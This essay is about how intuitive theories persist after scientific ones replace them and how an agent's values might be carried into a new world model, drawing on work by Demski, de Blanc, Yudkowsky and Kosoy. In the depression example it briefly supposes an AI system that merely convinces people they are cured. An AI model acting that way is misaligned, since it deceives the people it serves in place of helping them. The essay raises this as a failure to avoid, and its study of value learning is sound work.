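If a new theory replaces an old one, the old one should stop affecting people's judgments. Shtulman and Valcarcel (2011), in *Ghosts of Theories Past*, tested this by asking 65 college students to judge 200 statements as true or false as quickly as they could. For half the statements, the intuitive and scientific theories give the same answer, such as "The moon revolves around the Earth". For the other half they conflict, such as "The sun revolves around the Earth". The table shows five of the ten subject areas the statements covered.

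| Subject | Correct when the theories agree | Correct when they conflict | Extra time when they conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 90% | 74% | 0.60 s |
| Physiology | 94% | 71% | 0.52 s |
| Astronomy | 83% | 66% | 0.24 s |
| Evolution | 72% | 47% | 0.17 s |
| Mechanics | 78% | 50% | 0.15 s |

Students did no better than chance on the conflicting statements about evolution and mechanics, so many of them may never have adopted the scientific theory. Response times are better evidence that two theories coexist. Even when students answered correctly, they were reliably slower on the conflicting statements in nine of the ten subjects, as though they first had to reject another answer. The researchers balanced the wording and length of the statements, but some of the conflicting ones may have been less familiar. Fewer people have considered whether cold pennies are denser than hot ones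 than whether steel is denser than foam.

Shtulman and Valcarcel also concluded that the conflict is greater for theories that people learn later in life. The response times they report do not clearly support this. The paper's text gives an average delay of 507 milliseconds for topics learned later and 375 for those learned earlier, but the figures for individual topics average 300 and 376, respectively.

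*Tempering the tension between science and intuition* (Shtulman and Young, 2024) reports that 138 students judged counterintuitive statements more accurately, but just as slowly, after a tutorial that explained the science and refuted common misconceptions. The paper also describes a sign that the childhood concept of heaviness survives in adults. They quickly judge that a wooden ball is more likely to float than a lead ball of the same size, but they take longer if the wooden ball is large and the lead one small.

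Kelemen, Rottman and Seston (2013), in *Professional physical scientists display tenacious teleological tendencies*, asked physical scientists at leading American universities to judge explanations of natural phenomena. Some of the explanations wrongly gave nature a purpose, such as that moss forms around rocks to stop soil erosion. Even the scientists accepted more of these when they had to answer quickly, although they still did well on the control questions. Overall, they accepted fewer than other people did, but no fewer than humanities scholars, so their advantage probably came from long education rather than from science in particular. As Shtulman and Young point out, a physicist may think about moss no more often than anyone else, so the result is weaker evidence about how scientists think within their own specialities.

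Old ideas can also return without time pressure. In *Animist thinking in the elderly and in patients with Alzheimer’s disease*, Zaitchik and Solomon read people a list of animals, plants, natural phenomena and manufactured objects and asked whether each was alive.

| Group | No inanimate thing is alive | Some natural phenomena are alive | Some manufactured objects are alive too |
|---|---|---|---|
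| 20 healthy young adults | 95% | 5% | 0% |
| 20 healthy older adults | 70% | 30% | 0% |
| 24 people with Alzheimer's disease | 29% | 21% | 50% |

The patients' answers were systematic. All of them said that all four animals were alive, and they were much more likely to say that fire was alive (63%) than that a table was (4%). *Inferring Design* (Lombrozo, Kelemen and Zaitchik, 2007) found that patients also tended to favour explanations based on purpose, such as that rain exists so that plants and animals have water to drink.

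Zaitchik and Solomon suggest that the disease damages biological concepts but spares the ability to perceive agents. If so, patients may be arriving at childlike answers afresh, because fire moves as though it were acting by itself, rather than drawing on a theory stored since childhood. The experiments show that old answers remain available, but not that a whole old theory does. Some old concepts also survive because they are useful. For example, Mazzuca and colleagues found that chemists have an everyday concept of water alongside the chemical one.

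### Does core knowledge change?

Spelke holds that core systems function throughout life, which could explain why seeing something as an agent outlasts knowledge of biology. Rongzhi Liu and Fei Xu disagreed in a 2024 commentary on her book. They argued that people can revise core systems, since preschoolers and adults can set a core principle aside after seeing a few violations. In their experiments, people revised principles about agents more readily than principles about objects. When a ball seemed to go through a wall, some people looked for a gap.

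Spelke (2024), in *Response to commentaries on What Babies Know*, answers that these experiments changed people's beliefs but not the underlying core systems. She points out that core systems have the same characteristic limits in adults as in infants. Mathematicians working on difficult problems also activate the systems that children use for simple tasks with numbers and shapes, even though the mathematicians' explicit concepts are far more advanced.

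Spelke's answer is plausible, but if every change counts as a change of belief, no experiment could refute it. A fairer test would be to show people many balls passing through walls, then ask for predictions with and without time pressure. If she is right, people in a hurry should go back to expecting the wall to stop the ball.

### The woman who believed in ghosts

A change of theory can leave a value with too many possible objects or, in the harder case, with none. A child who wants a heavy anchor for her toy boat must decide how much weight and how much density she wants once she distinguishes the two. A boy who thinks it is wrong to kill living things may have to reconsider mowing the lawn when he learns that grass is alive.

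Wentworth used the example of a person who wants ghosts to be happy. At first this seems to need no solution, because if there are no ghosts, none of them are unhappy. Abram Demski, another AI alignment researcher, made the example harder in a follow-up that is also titled *The Pointers Problem*. Suppose a woman and almost everyone she knows try to please the ghosts of their ancestors, and this is how they explain why people should be honest, work hard and not murder their relatives. Then she learns that there are no ghosts. Demski describes three ways she might react:

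1. She keeps her values as nearly intact as possible and gives up only the explanation.
2. She gives up every value she had explained by ghosts, and is left with such things as physical pleasure and beauty.
3. She keeps some of these values and gives up others, perhaps by asking which she would have held anyway and which the belief in ghosts had distorted.

A helper who could predict her reaction still wouldn't know what to do for her, because she might not trust that reaction. She might want time to think, or advice from someone wiser. But her values may depend less on ghosts than she thinks. She probably loved her brother for his own sake, and if she keeps lighting incense for her ancestors, she may always have done it partly for the smell or the company.

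Demski's other example is depression. People commonly talk about it as a single hidden condition that causes various symptoms, but many psychologists think it is a set of problems that reinforce one another, such as poor sleep and low mood. Suppose an AI system represents each of these problems but has no variable for depression. Demski suggests that it should use a model that people have good reason to think tracks what they care about. They could trust such a model more than their own judgment, as they might trust an outstanding psychiatrist. The system should not conclude that there is nothing to cure, or settle for convincing people that they are cured.

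### Moving a value to a new theory

In 2011, Peter de Blanc proposed a mathematical way to carry an artificial agent's utility function from an old model into a new one. In outline, it works like this:

1. For each state in the new model, assign a probability that it corresponds to each state in the old one.
2. Adjust these probabilities until the two models agree as closely as possible about how the agent's actions change the world.
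3. Value each new state at the average value of the old states it corresponds to, weighted by the probabilities.

Suppose a gardener's model has only healthy plants, worth 10 to her, and sick plants, worth 0. She then learns that a plant can have an infection without symptoms. If such a plant's behavior best matches a mixture of 30% healthy and 70% sick, its value is 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 0 = 3.

This works for the gardener because she cares about how her plants will do. It would not work for the owner of the grandmother's ring, because the original and a perfect copy respond in the same way to everything she does. A method that matches states by their behaviour could therefore give the copy the original's value. Such a method would also find some counterpart for the ghosts, however poor. Demski would prefer a method that fails gracefully when there is no good translation.

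Eliezer Yudkowsky, who also works on AI alignment, has proposed that learning what something consists of should not, by default, change how much we value it, so we should transfer the value to the nearest real counterpart. He calls this rescuing the utility function. If a man wants a warm house and thinks that heat is an invisible fluid, he should still want a warm house when he learns that heat is the motion of molecules, because the motion does everything he wanted the fluid to do.

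Ghosts have several possible counterparts. The woman could honour what her ancestors wanted while they were alive, look after their descendants or preserve their memory. Which is nearest depends on what she valued about ghosts, and she may never have had to decide that. The counterparts can also conflict. Torguuds who valued the adopted girl's Mongol nature could value Mongol ancestry or Mongol customs instead, but the girl has the ancestry without the customs.

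### A starting model that never changes

The mathematician and AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy suggests a way to avoid these translations. Her ideal agent has a fixed starting model and states all its values in terms of that model. The model limits what can happen without determining exactly what will. Every later theory must include a rule that maps each of its states back to a state in the starting model, and must stay within that model's limits. The agent can then learn any number of new theories without restating its values.

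Suppose a woman's starting model has two states for her friend: in pain, worth −10 to her, and not in pain, worth 0. The model specifies only that a serious injury causes pain between 50% and 100% of the time. Later, she learns a theory of nerves with thousands of states, each of which maps to "in pain" or "not in pain". The theory is an acceptable refinement of her model if it implies that serious injuries cause pain 80% of the time, but not if it implies 20%. Any nerve state that maps to "in pain" is worth −10 to her.

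Kosoy thinks that a helper should adopt a person's starting assumptions as well as her values, so that its actions make sense from her point of view. The helper could still do better than she could, because it might have more information and computing power. Kosoy leaves open how to deal with theories that predict the same observations. Two such theories could disagree about whether a paralysed patient is in pain, and the person could not tell from her observations which one to use.

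Core knowledge seems like a good candidate for the starting model. It appears early, and if Spelke is right, everyone has it and it never changes. It is also loose, since it requires objects to move along continuous paths but doesn't specify which ones. A man who wants his stolen bicycle back could learn atomic physics and still treat a certain collection of atoms as a single lasting object.

But core knowledge lacks many of the things people posit and value. A system that does not distinguish a toy duck from a shoe could hardly distinguish the grandmother's ring from its copy. Clouds and heaps of sand do not behave like the objects in the core system, and there is no good evidence that core knowledge includes essences or true selves. People also acquire new values along with new concepts. A woman who wants to save living coral could not have stated that wish as a small child if she then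 thought coral was a kind of rock.

Core knowledge would not help much with ghosts either. The woman could represent a ghost as an agent, and under her later theory no such agent exists. But her starting model would need to include a value for a world without ghosts, and she has never had to think about such a world. Because core systems are unconscious, she also could not consult hers to find out what she values.

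### What people do when a value loses its basis

Children who stop believing in Santa Claus face a mild version of the ghost problem. In 1994, Carl Anderson and Norman Prentice reported interviews with 52 children who had found out the truth. The children mostly reacted positively, while their parents were mainly sad. But the children may not have cared much about Santa himself, and they could probably still look forward to presents.

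Adults who leave a religion have more to lose. Daryl Van Tongeren and colleagues (2021) compared people in several countries and found that formerly religious people tended to fall between religious and never-religious people in both values and behaviour. This fits Demski's first and third reactions better than the second. But people can leave a religion without deciding that its claims are false, and they may keep religious friends and habits that support their old values. The Tibetan monks who feared death despite denying a lasting self may be another example of people keeping a value after rejecting the belief it was based on.

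Some people also keep a moral judgment after losing an argument about the reasons for it. In interviews by Jonathan Haidt and colleagues, students heard about an adult brother and sister who have sex once, in secret, using contraception. Many still called it wrong after the interviewer had answered each of their objections. Edward Royzman and colleagues later found that most people did not believe the act could be harmless, so the interviewer had not removed their reasons. To test what happens to a value when people lose their reasons for it, researchers have to check that people no longer believe those reasons.

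Natural vanillin would suit such a test. Researchers could find shoppers who pay extra for it because they think its molecules differ from synthetic ones, teach them that the molecules are identical, and check that they believe it. Some might keep paying extra without being able to explain why. Others might start paying extra only for vanilla from small farms, having moved the value to something real, and the rest might buy the cheaper kind. The researchers should then retest everyone under time pressure, because the old preference may return if the old theory persists alongside the new one.
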